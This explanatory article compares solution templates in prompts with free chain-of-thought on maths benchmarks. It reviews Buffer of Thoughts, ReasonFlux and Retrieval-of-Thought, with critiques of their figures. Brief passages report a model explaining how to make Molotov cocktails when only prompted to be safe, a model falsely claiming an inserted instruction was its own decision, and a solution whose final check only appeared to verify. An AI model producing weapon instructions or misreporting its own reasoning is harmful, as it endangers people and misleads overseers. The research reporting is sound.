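# Solution templates in prompts for mathematical reasoning: do models follow them, and do they save effort compared with free chain-of-thought?

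## What is a solution template, and what is it compared with?

A solution template is an ordered list of general steps for solving a type of problem, given to a language model before it starts to answer. For a pair of simultaneous equations, the steps might be to isolate one unknown, substitute the result into the other equation, and solve. The usual alternative is free chain-of-thought, in which the model still reasons step by step but chooses the method itself. Mathematics is well suited to comparing the two because answers are easy to mark and many problems can be solved with a few standard methods. A template may not help, since the model may ignore the steps, follow them and still get the answer wrong, or write more to reach the same answer.

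### Tokens, prompts and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, "highest" may split into "high" and "est" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*). OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing, including the question and any instructions, examples or background. The model then writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, so what the model writes early on can change what it concludes later.

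Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight sample questions into the prompt, each with its reasoning written out before the answer. The largest models of the day imitated the pattern on new questions, and their scores on a set of school word problems more than doubled. In control tests, scores were not noticeably better than with ordinary prompting when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or gave its reasoning only after the answer. The gain therefore seems to have come from the content of the steps and their position before the answer. A few months later Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got large improvements without any examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

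Current models mostly don't need to be told to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace before its final answer, often between "think" tags. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the company trained a precursor, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. As training went on, its responses grew longer and it began to reconsider what it had already written, often with a "wait" or an "alternatively". Researchers count words like these to estimate path switches, the points where a model drops one approach for another. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that thinking is always on in several of the newest Claude models. OpenAI has told users of its o-series reasoning models to leave out "think step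 by step", according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*.

The meaning of free chain-of-thought has changed since 2022, when the person writing the prompt had to get the model to reason at all. A reasoning model already works through problems in its own way, which can interfere with following a template.

### One small problem, and four things a template is not

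Take this problem: find two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. (They are 3 and 7.) A solution template for it could be:

1. Write one equation for each fact.
2. Use one equation to remove an unknown from the other.
3. Solve the equation that remains.

For a sum of 10 and a product of 21, the three steps in the list give y = 10 − x, then x(10 − x) = 21, then x² − 10x + 21 = 0, which factors into (x − 3)(x − 7) = 0. The list contains neither 10 nor 21, so the same steps would also work for a sum of 7 and a product of 12, or for finding the sides of a rectangle from its perimeter and area. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) defines a template in much the same way, as an ordered sequence of reasoning steps. Its system assembles templates from a store of earlier ones and allows at most eight steps.

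People most often confuse templates with worked examples. A worked example shows the method applied to particular numbers. If two numbers have a sum of 7 and a product of 12, then x(7 − x) = 12, which rearranges to x² − 7x + 12 = 0 and gives 3 and 4. The model has to work out which parts carry over to a sum of 10 and a product of 21. Wei and colleagues used prompts of this kind. In practice, the two can overlap. Anthropic suggests presenting each example as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer, which puts a small template inside the example. One of the templates that Ahmed and colleagues print has a one-line example attached to its only step.

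An output format specifies how the solution should look on the page. "Step 1: [Concise description]", followed by "Step 2: [Concise description]", contains no mathematics, and a model could fill in both lines with guesswork. Confusing an output format with a solution template can lead to misreading experiments, because the prompt that Ahmed and colleagues used for free chain-of-thought contained exactly this layout. It was "free" in the sense that the model could choose the method.

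A chat template, which is distinct from a solution template, is the fixed set of markers that joins the messages in a chat into one stream of text and indicates where each begins and ends. Each message has a role; OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* lists developer, user and assistant. The markers are the same whatever the user asks, but they determine where a solution template can go. Normally the solution template's steps are in the user's message. Someone who controls the raw text can instead use what researchers call a thinking intervention, placing the steps after the marker that opens the model's turn, at the start of the reasoning trace, as if the model had written them.

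Unlike a template, a complete algorithm specifies every operation. For the problem above, the algorithm would be to square the sum, subtract four times the product, and take the square root. Adding that root to the sum and halving gives one number, and subtracting it from the sum and halving gives the other. With a sum of 10 and a product of 21, this gives 100 − 84 = 16, a root of 4, and the numbers 7 and 3. Step 3 of the template is only to solve the remaining equation, so the model still has to notice that the equation is quadratic and choose a method. A model that attempts a template and fails may have been unable to work out a step like this, whereas one that attempts a complete algorithm and fails has made a mistake in carrying it out.

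### Right answer without the template, wrong answer with it

Suppose a model receives the three-step template but instead factors 21 as 1 × 21 or 3 × 7, notes that 3 + 7 = 10, and concludes that the numbers are 3 and 7. This solution is correct and quick, but it doesn't use the template. A grader who checks only the final answer will give it full marks and might credit the template.

Ahmed and colleagues gave a model a competition problem that asks for the product xy, given that log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10. The prompt included a one-step template, which was to take logarithms of both sides. The model reached the right answer, 25, after 6,746 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), compared with 6,022 tokens without the template. The researchers concluded that the model did not follow the template. However, in the excerpt they print, the model does take natural logarithms of both sides at one point,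 so their conclusion involves some judgment.

In the opposite case, the model attempts every step in the right order but gets the wrong answer. It writes y = 10 − x and substitutes to get x(10 − x) = 21, but then makes a sign error and gets x² − 10x − 21 = 0. It solves that equation correctly and reports roughly 11.8 and −1.8.

The following terms distinguish these cases. *Adherence* is the degree to which the model's working uses the supplied steps, whether or not the answer is right. The factor-pair solution uses none of them, and the solution with the sign error uses all of them. *Execution* means carrying out the supplied steps correctly, which the solution with the sign error fails to do. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a related "knowing-doing gap", in which a model states the correct algorithm for a problem but makes errors in following it. *Accuracy* is the share of final answers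 that are correct.

Scoring only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which a model had reached the right answer and found that two had done so by coincidence. They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers, and in 46% of these the reasoning was almost right, with a flaw such as a calculator error or one missing step. An accuracy score counts these solutions the same as ones that made no sense.

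*Efficiency* is the tokens, time or money spent for a given accuracy. Accuracy is part of the definition because a model that stops after fifty tokens without solving the problem is cheap but not efficient. Providers typically charge two to five times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads, according to Ahmed and colleagues, and writing is slower because the model produces tokens one at a time. A template of a few dozen tokens therefore saves money if it shortens the output even slightly. That benefit could be lost if accuracy falls or the model reasons just as long as before.

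### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of problems. GSM8K has about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems, such as dividing trays of cookies among 16 people. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from a larger set of high-school competition mathematics. The AMC is an American multiple-choice contest for school students. Its top scorers qualify for the AIME, a harder exam where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

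An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so each is worth 6.67 percentage points, or 3.33 if a test set combines both of a year's papers. Ahmed and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 53.33% on AIME 2025 with free reasoning and 60% with a template in the prompt, which is the difference between eight correct answers and nine. Their AMC set has 40 problems, but the largest model they tested solved 39 of them without a template, so a template could add at most one correct answer. Token counts don't move in fixed steps like this, although with 15 problems one very long trace can still change the average noticeably.

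### Why supply one, and why not

The main argument for templates is that they should reduce searching. Without one, a reasoning model often tries several wrong paths before it finds a good one, and a sensible first step could spare it most of them. This could save a lot on an AIME problem, where the trace may run to thousands of tokens, but hardly anything on the sum-and-product problem. Templates should also make the method predictable, which matters to a teacher who wants to see substitution rather than a lucky guess. They should make the working easier to check too, because a reader who knows what ought to appear after step 2 can find the sign error almost at once. These benefits all depend on the model actually using the steps.

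The argument for leaving the model alone is that it may find a better method than the template's. If two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 21, they lie equally far on either side of 5, so they can be written as 5 − d and 5 + d. Their product is 25 − d² = 21, so d is 2. This is shorter than the template's route, and someone could easily write the template without having thought of it. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips*, an older guide, compares a small template (identify the variables, set up the equation, solve for x) with an open request to think thoroughly and try different methods. It recommends starting with the open request and adding specific steps only after reading what the model did, though it says the model can follow complex structured steps when necessary. The company's current guide still recommends general instructions, because Claude's reasoning "frequently exceeds what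 a human would prescribe". This is a vendor's advice about its own products, and carries less weight than a measured comparison would.

A template can also be wrong for the problem. Suppose the model receives the steps for finding two numbers from their sum and their *difference*: halve each, then add the halves to get one number and subtract them to get the other. If it treats 21 as the difference, it gets 15.5 and −5.5, which is the wrong answer even though it chose to follow the template and carried out every step correctly. A model that ignored this template would do better, so low adherence is not always a fault. The prompt in the logarithm example told the model to use the steps "if applicable" and otherwise to treat them as a guide, so a model that departed from them was arguably still following the prompt.

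## How are templates written, stored and matched to a problem?

A template for a single type of problem, like the three steps for a sum and a product, is easy to write by hand. A system that must handle any competition problem needs a library of templates and a way to choose from it. Many systems choose by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a small model computes from a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Similarity is usually measured with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. The search is fast. Ahmed and colleagues measured about 0.04 seconds per problem, while their models took more than a minute on average to reason freely to an answer.

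### Buffer of Thoughts: the model writes its own library

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Buffer of Thoughts*, had a language model write templates by looking back at problems it had just solved. The prompt for this takes the model through three stages:

1. Summarise the core task: what type of problem it is and what makes it hard. For a sum of 10 and a product of 21, that would be two unknowns whose sum and product lead to a quadratic equation.
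2. Describe the solution steps in general terms, including the variables, the key equations, the choice of method and how to check the result.
3. Write a template that would work for other problems of the same type.

Each template gets a short description and one of six categories, such as mathematical reasoning or code programming. Before storing a new template, the system compares its description with every description in the library. It discards the template as redundant unless the highest similarity is below a threshold, which the researchers recommend setting between 0.5 and 0.7. The published procedure doesn't check that a solution is correct before the model turns it into a template.

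The model first rewrites a new problem by listing the important values and constraints, then stating a more general version of the problem. The system compares this text with the stored descriptions and selects the closest template if the similarity reaches the threshold. The model then receives the rewritten problem and the template, with an instruction to follow the template directly and fill in the details. If no template is close enough, the model uses one of three very general structures instead.

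The word "template" is used broadly here. The template for quadratic equations is practically a complete algorithm, in which the model computes b² − 4ac, uses its sign to determine what kind of roots there are, and applies the standard formula. The template for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which four given numbers must combine to make 24, is the outline of a Python program that tries the possible combinations.

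That program probably explains much of the best-known result. With GPT-4, Buffer of Thoughts solved 82.4% of Game of 24 puzzles, against 11.0% for chain-of-thought and 74.0% for tree of thoughts, a method that explores several lines of reasoning over many calls to the model. On grade-school word problems in several languages, the improvement over chain-of-thought was much smaller, from 85.5% to 89.2%. Yang and colleagues report that Buffer of Thoughts needed only 12% of the cost of methods like tree of thoughts. This is not a saving over free chain-of-thought, which needs just one call.

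Later comparisons test whether Buffer of Thoughts still helps a model that already reasons at length. Ahmed and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B, which solved four of the 15 problems in AIME 2025 with the method and eight with free reasoning. The model used about 50,200 input and output tokens per problem with Buffer of Thoughts, compared with 11,500 with free reasoning. Yang and colleagues had warned that a weaker model may write poor templates, which could partly explain these results.

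The library can also be small. The official code comes with 21 mathematics templates, according to *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which reused them. Instead of using the numerical storage rule, that study asked a language model whether the new template takes a fundamentally different approach from the nearest existing one. This seems a better test, since two descriptions can use similar words for different methods.

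### ReasonFlux: a template as a catalogue record

Several of the same researchers built a larger library a year later. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux*, argue that similarity search over unstructured text works less well as a library grows, so they gave every template a record with six fields. Slightly condensed, one of their records is:

- *Name:* Five-Step Method for Solving Absolute Value Inequalities.
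- *Tags:* absolute value inequalities; solving inequalities; combining numerical and graphical methods.
- *Description:* a structured way to solve these inequalities, mainly by squaring both sides or by dividing the number line into intervals.
- *Scope:* inequalities such as |x − a| > b or |f(x)| > |g(x)|, especially those with several absolute value signs.
- *Application steps:* (1) Put the inequality into standard form, with a right side that is not negative. (2) Choose a strategy. (3) Either square both sides, simplify, factor and read the solution off a number line, or split the line where each absolute value is zero and solve each interval separately. (4) Check the endpoints in the original inequality. (5) If using intervals, combine their solutions.
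- *Example:* solve |x − 1| > |2x + 3|.

Squaring both sides of the example inequality and simplifying gives (3x + 2)(x + 4) < 0, so x lies between −4 and −2/3. The name and tags help with finding the template, while the steps and example show how to use it. Unlike the quadratic template in Buffer of Thoughts, this one leaves the model a real decision at step 2.

The researchers built the library by having Google's Gemini 2.0 summarise solutions to the 7,500 training problems in the MATH collection and about 2,000 Chinese high-school competition problems. This produced roughly 500 templates. Some aren't procedures; one is essentially a list of formulas for distances between points and lines. For a hard problem, a model the researchers trained for this purpose plans a sequence of templates and looks up each one by its name and tags.

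A model wrote the library, and this shows in places. In one template, on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the worked example contains the kind of false start that templates are supposed to prevent. The model starts one way, writes that the expression "needs to be adjusted to fit the form", and then begins again with a "better solution".

The researchers also tested how much templates help when the match is certain to be correct. They took 100 templates, had OpenAI's o1-preview write 50 variants of each one's example problem, and gave six non-reasoning models the correct template for each variant. Accuracy rose by 22 to 28 percentage points, for instance from 47.6% to 75.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. However, each template's record includes the example problem that the variants were based on. If the models saw the whole record, they had a worked solution to a very similar problem,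 so the template's steps may explain only part of the gain.

### Retrieval-of-Thought: a graph of single steps

Ahmed and colleagues split about 3,340 templates from a later version of the ReasonFlux library into individual steps. They wanted to assemble a new template for each problem, using steps from different sources if necessary. They arranged the steps in a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each point is one step, labelled with its template's type and some subject tags.

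Two kinds of link connect the steps. A sequential link runs from each step to the next one in the same template. A semantic link runs in both directions between steps that have similar embeddings, whichever templates they come from. The threshold for a semantic link is 0.85 on a scale that adds 1 to the cosine similarity and halves the result, so it corresponds to a cosine of 0.70. Ahmed and colleagues chose this value because it gives each step three or four semantic links on average, and the number drops sharply above about 0.87. These reasons concern the shape of the graph and don't establish that two linked steps do the same mathematical job.

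The case for sharing steps depends on how often they recur. When Ahmed and colleagues compared the steps in solutions to AIME and AMC problems with those in their store, many of the best matches had similarities between 0.40 and 0.80. They interpret this as strong overlap, but most of that range is below their own threshold for calling two steps similar, on either scale.

To build a template, the system first discards every step whose type and tags don't fit the problem. It then gives each remaining step a score:

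R = 0.8 × similarity + 0.2 × (1 if the step opens a template, otherwise 0)

The similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the step and the problem. In an invented example, "write one equation for each fact" opens one template and has a similarity of 0.70, while "solve the quadratic equation" comes from the middle of another and has a similarity of 0.85. The opening step scores 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.76, and the middle step scores only 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68, although it is more similar to the problem. The 0.2 bonus is equivalent to 0.25 of similarity, so the middle step would need a similarity above 0.95 to score higher.

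This preference helps keep the template coherent, since "Solve the quadratic equation" is not much use to a model that hasn't yet written any equations. But opening steps are often the least informative part of a template, so a system that chooses by the first step could pick the wrong template because of a few words. Of the five templates in the *ReasonFlux* appendix, two begin by confirming that the variables are positive and only later introduce different inequalities. Ahmed and colleagues chose the weight of 0.8 because a higher one added little similarity and made templates noticeably more likely to begin in the middle.

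Starting from the first step, the system scores every step linked to the current one in the graph. The score is the step's cosine similarity to the problem, plus 1 if it is the next step in the same template. The system adds the highest-scoring step to the list and repeats the process from there. For example, if the next step in the template has a similarity of 0.40 and a semantic link leads to a step in another template with a similarity of 0.90, the system chooses the next step because it scores 1.40. Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, the system could jump to another template only if the next step had a negative similarity to the problem, which should be rare.

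The walk stops when the list has eight steps, when the current step has no links left to follow, or when the best score falls below a threshold. The paper uses the same symbol for this threshold as for the one for semantic links, so its value is presumably also 0.85. The next step in a template will almost always pass it, so the threshold can matter only once the template has run out. At that point, the candidates are steps that resemble the one just added, so a jump may repeat that step in other words.

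Ahmed and colleagues present the recombination of steps as their main advance over Buffer of Thoughts. As printed, their formulas allow little recombination, so most assembled templates should be one stored template, or the end of one, occasionally with an addition. The template for the logarithm problem had only one step. If the code follows the formulas, that step had no successor, so it was either a one-step template or the last step of a longer one. The assembled template goes into the prompt or, as a thinking intervention, at the start of the reasoning trace, where it shortens the output considerably more.

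### What can go wrong before the model starts

The most obvious failure is matching a problem to the wrong template. Embeddings capture what a text is about, but the right method can depend on a single symbol. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² + y² = 1, which is equivalent to √(a² + b²) = 1. Current retrieval models often place it closer to x + y = 1, a different problem that looks similar. Likewise, a template for finding two numbers from their sum and difference has almost the same description as one for finding them from their sum and product.

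*Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) tested how well two widely available embedding models could find reworded versions of 500 competition problems in a collection of 117,088. The collection contained one reworded version of each problem, the true match, along with decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. With the heaviest rewording, neither model ever ranked the true match first. One model placed it in the top ten for 55% of problems and the other for 21%. With light rewording, the true match was in the top ten at least 95% of the time, but first for only 12% and 9% of problems. In one case, the top-ranked problem was identical to the original except for a flipped inequality, and it scored 0.860 against 0.821 for the true match.

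These figures exaggerate the danger for an ordinary library, which doesn't contain a decoy for every problem, but they suggest that a system should fetch several candidates and use something better than an embedding to choose among them. When Rashid and Kellis had language models pick from the top ten, the models recovered between 5% and 63% of the matches that were in the list but not in first place. Both extremes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which recovered 63% with light rewording and 5% with heavy rewording. *SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding models trained for reasoning were best at finding related problems, though all the models struggled in algebra and calculus, where much of the meaning is in the symbols. Retrieval-of-Thought, by contrast, uses a small general-purpose embedding model from 2023.

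It is less clear how much a wrong match harms the final answer. Wen and colleagues found that related problems help only when they share the structure of the new one. One DeepSeek model gained up to 12%, or about four more correct answers on their 35 test problems. Rashid and Kellis gave another DeepSeek model either no help, a deliberately bad match, or an equivalent problem with its solution, and its accuracy on 210 problems was between 67% and 70% in all three conditions. But the model solved nearly everything it finished within its token limit, so a good match had almost nothing to improve. Both experiments also supplied whole problems, which a model may treat differently from a list of steps.

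Even the right template can be worded too generally or too specifically to be useful. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reduces each solution to a few strategies, typically three to five, from a list of 30 based on standard guides to competition mathematics. This makes solutions easier to compare, but a strategy at this level might be no more than "use symmetry". For two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, that advice helps only if the model already recognizes that they can be written as 5 − d and 5 + d. "Substitute y = 10 − x" is too specific, because it doesn't work for a sum of 7. A step like "use one equation to remove an unknown from the other" is specific enough to carry out and general enough to reuse.

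Some evidence supports condensing reasoning traces. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that giving models past traces improved their performance, and that more compact and structured versions improved it further. But cutting templates into single steps, as Retrieval-of-Thought does, can remove context that a step depends on. For example, Step 2 of the method for absolute value inequalities includes the sentence "Step 3 will present two options", which makes no sense if a different step follows it.

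Retrieval-of-Thought also relied on human labels that a working system would lack. Ahmed and colleagues labelled the AIME and AMC problems by hand as algebraic, geometric and so on, and the system used those labels to discard steps before it compared any embeddings. They suggest that a small classifier could do the labelling, but they didn't train one, so the effect of its mistakes is unknown. Even correct labels can exclude a useful template, because problems from entirely different topics may share a solution strategy, as Georgiev and colleagues point out. For example, finding the sides of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 21 is a geometry problem, but a filter that admits only geometric templates would discard the algebraic one that solves it.

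Finally, the library may overlap with the test. If a template was distilled from a test problem, it reveals the method, and a higher score is weak evidence of improvement on new problems. Ahmed and colleagues checked by hand that none of their templates overlapped with the test problems. However, a template contains no numbers and may look nothing like the problem it came from, so a manual check could miss overlap. They also created overlap deliberately by building a separate graph from copies of AIME and AMC problems with altered constants, then testing on the originals. With the template in the prompt, accuracy rose for three of four models and fell for the other.

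Buffer of Thoughts raises a milder version of the issue because its library grows during use. Yang and colleagues ran it for four rounds of 50 problems from each test set, and accuracy rose steadily as templates from earlier rounds became available. Its later scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of a model that is given each problem without any record of the others, though users may want a system that keeps learning in this way.

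## Does a template in the prompt change how a reasoning model works?

Putting a template in the prompt made little difference in the most direct test available, the Retrieval-of-Thought experiment, in which a system assembles a template for each problem from a library of single steps. With the template in the prompt, most models got about as many problems right as when they reasoned freely, and all used slightly more tokens. Placing the same template at the start of the reasoning trace had a much larger effect. The models wrote less, and the smallest ones far less, but most also got more problems wrong.

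### Three versions of each problem

Ahmed and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The published results correspond to 112 problems, 40 from the AMC and 72 from three years of the AIME.

Each model received every problem in three versions. In the free version, the prompt asked for an efficient and clear solution and suggested a layout for the steps. In the second, the prompt contained the template and included an instruction to use the steps if they applied and otherwise to treat them as a guide. In the third, the template came after the marker that opens the reasoning trace and was worded as if the model had written it. This text begins with a statement of intent to follow the steps, then lists them and breaks off at "Using step 1", where the model continues.

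The versions differ in more than the template. Only the free prompt asked for efficiency, which may have shortened the free solutions a little and made the template in the prompt look worse. The third version adds about 70 tokens of wording around the template and starts the model partway through the working, so it can't open with its usual "Okay, let's try to solve this". The experiment didn't include a fourth version with that wording but no steps, which would have shown how much the template itself contributed.

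The table gives averages over the four tests, recomputed from the detailed results in the paper's appendix. The token counts include the prompt, which averages only about 270 to 340 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, free | Template in prompt | Template in trace | Tokens, free | Template in prompt | Template in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.6% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 10,102 | 10,567 (+4.6%) | 3,736 (−63.0%) |
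| 1.7B | 45.2% | 41.6% | 31.9% | 10,679 | 11,321 (+6.0%) | 7,998 (−25.1%) |
| 4B | 65.6% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 9,620 | 10,417 (+8.3%) | 8,490 (−11.8%) |
| 8B | 65.7% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 10,821 | 11,064 (+2.3%) | 9,672 (−10.6%) |
| 14B | 77.2% | 74.0% | 68.9% | 9,226 | 9,953 (+7.9%) | 9,196 (−0.3%) |

The results are nearly the same when counting only what the models wrote. Output grew by 3% to 9% when the template was in the prompt. When the template was in the trace, output shrank by 65%, 26%, 13%, 11% and 1%, from the smallest model to the largest.

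According to the abstract, the method saves tokens while maintaining accuracy. The appendix supports the accuracy claim for the 4B model, which solved 78 of the 112 problems without the template in the trace and 77 with it. The 8B model went from 77 to 74, a difference that could easily be luck. But the 14B model fell from 89 to 79, the 1.7B model from 57 to 40, and the 0.6B model from 23 to 7.

The discussion in the body of the paper gives different figures from the appendix. For the 1.7B model, it reports roughly 44% with the template in the trace and 46% without, while the appendix averages are 32% and 45%. For the 8B model with the template in the trace, it reports 83%, while the appendix average is 63%. The appendix seems more reliable because its token counts, prices and scores are consistent with each other. However, AIME 2023 and AIME 2025 appear to be swapped between two of its tables,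 so a score labelled 2025 may belong to 2023, though this doesn't affect the averages.

The result for the prompt doesn't seem to depend on how the system assembles its templates. When Ahmed and colleagues put whole stored templates in the prompt, token use rose by 1% to 4% and accuracy changed by between −2 and +3 points. At every size, the stored templates did at least as well as the assembled ones, to within a tenth of a point.

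### How thinking intervention works

Thinking intervention works because a language model has no separate record of who wrote the preceding text. If someone inserts "I should remove one unknown first" at the start of the reasoning trace, the model continues much as it would if it had written the sentence itself.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) turned this into a general method. A program monitors the trace as the model writes it and adds a prepared sentence when the latest tokens match a chosen trigger. The model then continues from that sentence. The trigger can be the marker that opens the trace, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait". In tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, a sentence at the start of the trace had more influence than the same sentence in the middle or at the end. The researchers suspect that a line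 of reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs. The method works without training but needs control of the raw text, which most providers of closed models don't offer.

The researchers first tested a reminder of the rules in the reasoning trace, using about 500 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Across six models, the reminder raised the share of fully compliant answers by 0.6 to 8.9 percentage points compared with no reminder. Most of that benefit came from having a reminder at all. Comparing it with the same reminder in the prompt is a better test of where to put a template. The share was 0.9 to 2.6 points higher with the reminder in the trace for four models, the same for one, and 1.7 points lower for the largest.

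The reminder's position mattered more when the input contained a distraction. In one test, the input included an irrelevant instruction. A 32-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction 35% of the time with no reminder, 46% with a reminder in the prompt, 50% with one in the reasoning trace, and 66% with both.

The result most relevant to mathematics comes from MATH-500. The reminder in the prompt was to solve the problem "without thinking too much", and the one in the trace was the same instruction in the first person. For two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output), reasoning was 24% and 23% shorter with the reminder in the trace, 14% and 12% shorter with it in the prompt, and 38% and 39% shorter with both. For a third model, QwQ-32B, reasoning was only 4% shorter with the reminder in the trace and 12% shorter with it in the prompt. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 points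 of the score without a reminder.

That sentence contains no mathematics, yet for two of the three models it saved about as large a share of tokens as the template in the trace saved for Qwen3-1.7B, with almost no loss. The models and problems were different, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. Still, a shorter trace alone doesn't show that a model used the method in a template.

### Does the model pay more attention to its own trace?

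The researchers attribute their results to attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. They report that reasoning tokens draw mostly on the trace and little on the prompt, so an instruction has more influence in the trace than in the prompt.

The detailed evidence for this comes from a single case. The researchers asked a 14-billion-parameter model how people made Molotov cocktails, with either "You are a safe assistant" in the prompt or "I am a safe assistant" in the trace, and plotted attention in the model's final layer. Later tokens attended considerably more to the sentence in the trace. But with that sentence the model refused almost at once, while with the prompt version it wrote a long explanation of how to make the weapon. The refusal trace was only a few sentences long, so all of its tokens were close to the safety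 sentence, which could explain the extra attention. One prompt and one layer aren't enough to separate this effect of distance from a general tendency to attend more to the trace.

Other experiments give some support to the broader idea that the opening of a trace has an unusually strong influence on what follows. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cut traces off at various points and sampled new answers from each. Even very short openings largely determined whether the model would refuse, and later thinking rarely changed that. Refusing is a single yes-or-no decision, though, and a mathematical solution involves many decisions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting a first-person ban on mentioning Abraham Lincoln into DeepSeek-R1's trace, with a statement that the ban was the model's own decision. The model continued in the same voice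 and repeated that the decision was its own.

But reasoning models don't always follow inserted text. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) placed complete, correct solutions in the models' reasoning traces, as if the models had written them. The models often generated many more tokens, questioning the solution or discarding it. On one especially hard problem, none of them confidently reached the right answer, even with the solution already in the trace.

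### The logarithm problem: 920 tokens or 6,022

The best illustration of what the template in the trace can do is the logarithm problem introduced earlier, which comes from AIME 2024 and which Ahmed and colleagues print in all three versions. It asks for xy, where x and y are greater than 1 and

log_x(y^x) = log_y(x^(4y)) = 10.

An exponent inside a logarithm can move out to the front, which gives two simpler equations:

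x · log_x(y) = 10

4y · log_y(x) = 10

Multiplying them gives 4xy · log_x(y) · log_y(x) = 100. The two logarithms are reciprocals, just as log₂(8) is 3 and log₈(2) is 1/3, so their product is 1. That leaves 4xy = 100, so xy = 25.

The model answered 25 in every version. It wrote 920 tokens with the template in the trace, 6,746 with the template in the prompt, and 6,022 with free reasoning. The template's only step was to take logarithms of both sides to bring the exponents down, with a one-line example. The problem already consists of logarithms, so only the part about exponents is useful. The template doesn't mention the other step in the solution, noticing that the two logarithms are reciprocals.

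The short solution uses both moves and reaches 25. Its final check takes x = 5 and y = 5, notes that both are greater than 1, and concludes that the solution is valid. But these values don't satisfy the original equations, which require both logarithms to equal 10. The first is log₅(5⁵) = 5 and the second is log₅(5²⁰) = 20. The correct values are roughly x = 1.53 and y = 16.3.

In the free solution, the model tried the same pair and tested it, whereas the short solution only appeared to check it. The model compared 5⁵ = 3,125 with 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625, found that they didn't match, and kept returning to the problem. It finally attributed the contradiction to a substitution error. That explanation is also wrong, because x = y = 5 has the right product but isn't the solution.

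So some of the saving came from weaker checking. This did no harm here, because the problem asks only for the product and the algebra was right. But a check like this would miss a wrong first answer, which may partly explain why accuracy fell in most of the models. The example is also far from typical, because its 85% saving compared with free reasoning is well above the average for any of the five models.

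### Fewer changes of direction

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the shorter traces to fewer path switches, which they counted from words such as "however" and "instead". With the template in the trace, the average number of switches per solution fell from 29.1 to 5.3 for the 0.6B model and from 24.0 to 12.7 for the 1.7B model. For the three larger models, it fell by 14% to 23%. They give no counts for the template in the prompt.

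A shorter text will normally contain fewer of these words, so the rate is more informative than the total. Dividing by the average output gives the following rates per 1,000 tokens:

- 0.6B: from 3.1 to 1.7
- 1.7B: from 2.5 to 1.7
- 4B: from 3.1 to 3.0
- 8B: from 2.0 to 1.7
- 14B: from 2.4 to 1.9

With a template, the two smallest models changed direction less often. The 4B model wrote less but switched at almost the same rate, so its traces seem to have been shorter versions of the same kind of reasoning. The 14B model made 23% fewer switches, but its traces were almost as long, so it must have written more of something else.

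The counts also include both useful and pointless path switches. If a model writes "however" and then finds a sign error, that counts as a switch. Accuracy fell in four of the five models, so some of the missing switches would probably have been corrections.

### Why did the smallest models save most?

Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is that small models are better at following instructions. They argue that reinforcement learning (training with rewards) strengthens a model's own reasoning but makes it follow instructions less closely, and that larger models go through more of this training. They didn't directly measure whether the solutions used the template's steps, but the explanation's implications can be checked against the other results.

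If small models were more obedient, they should also respond to a template in the prompt. But both of the smallest models wrote more when given one, so it didn't save tokens.

The researchers also ran the experiment on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with a separate library of science templates. With the template in the prompt, output barely changed for the two smallest models but fell by 12%, 19% and 17% for the 4B, 8B and 14B models, whose accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. This is the reverse of what the explanation predicts. With the template in the trace, the savings didn't decline steadily with size either. From the smallest model to the largest, they were 80%, 74%, 45%, 68% and 51%. The published percentages suggest that each model answered a different number of questions, somewhere between 43 and 68, so comparisons across sizes are rough, but they still don't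 show a simple relationship between model size and the template's effect.

On MATH-500, the same sentence in the trace saved 24% in a 14-billion-parameter model and 23% in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. QwQ-32B also has 32 billion parameters but hardly responded. This suggests that how a model was trained matters more than its size, which would be consistent with the researchers' point about reinforcement learning.

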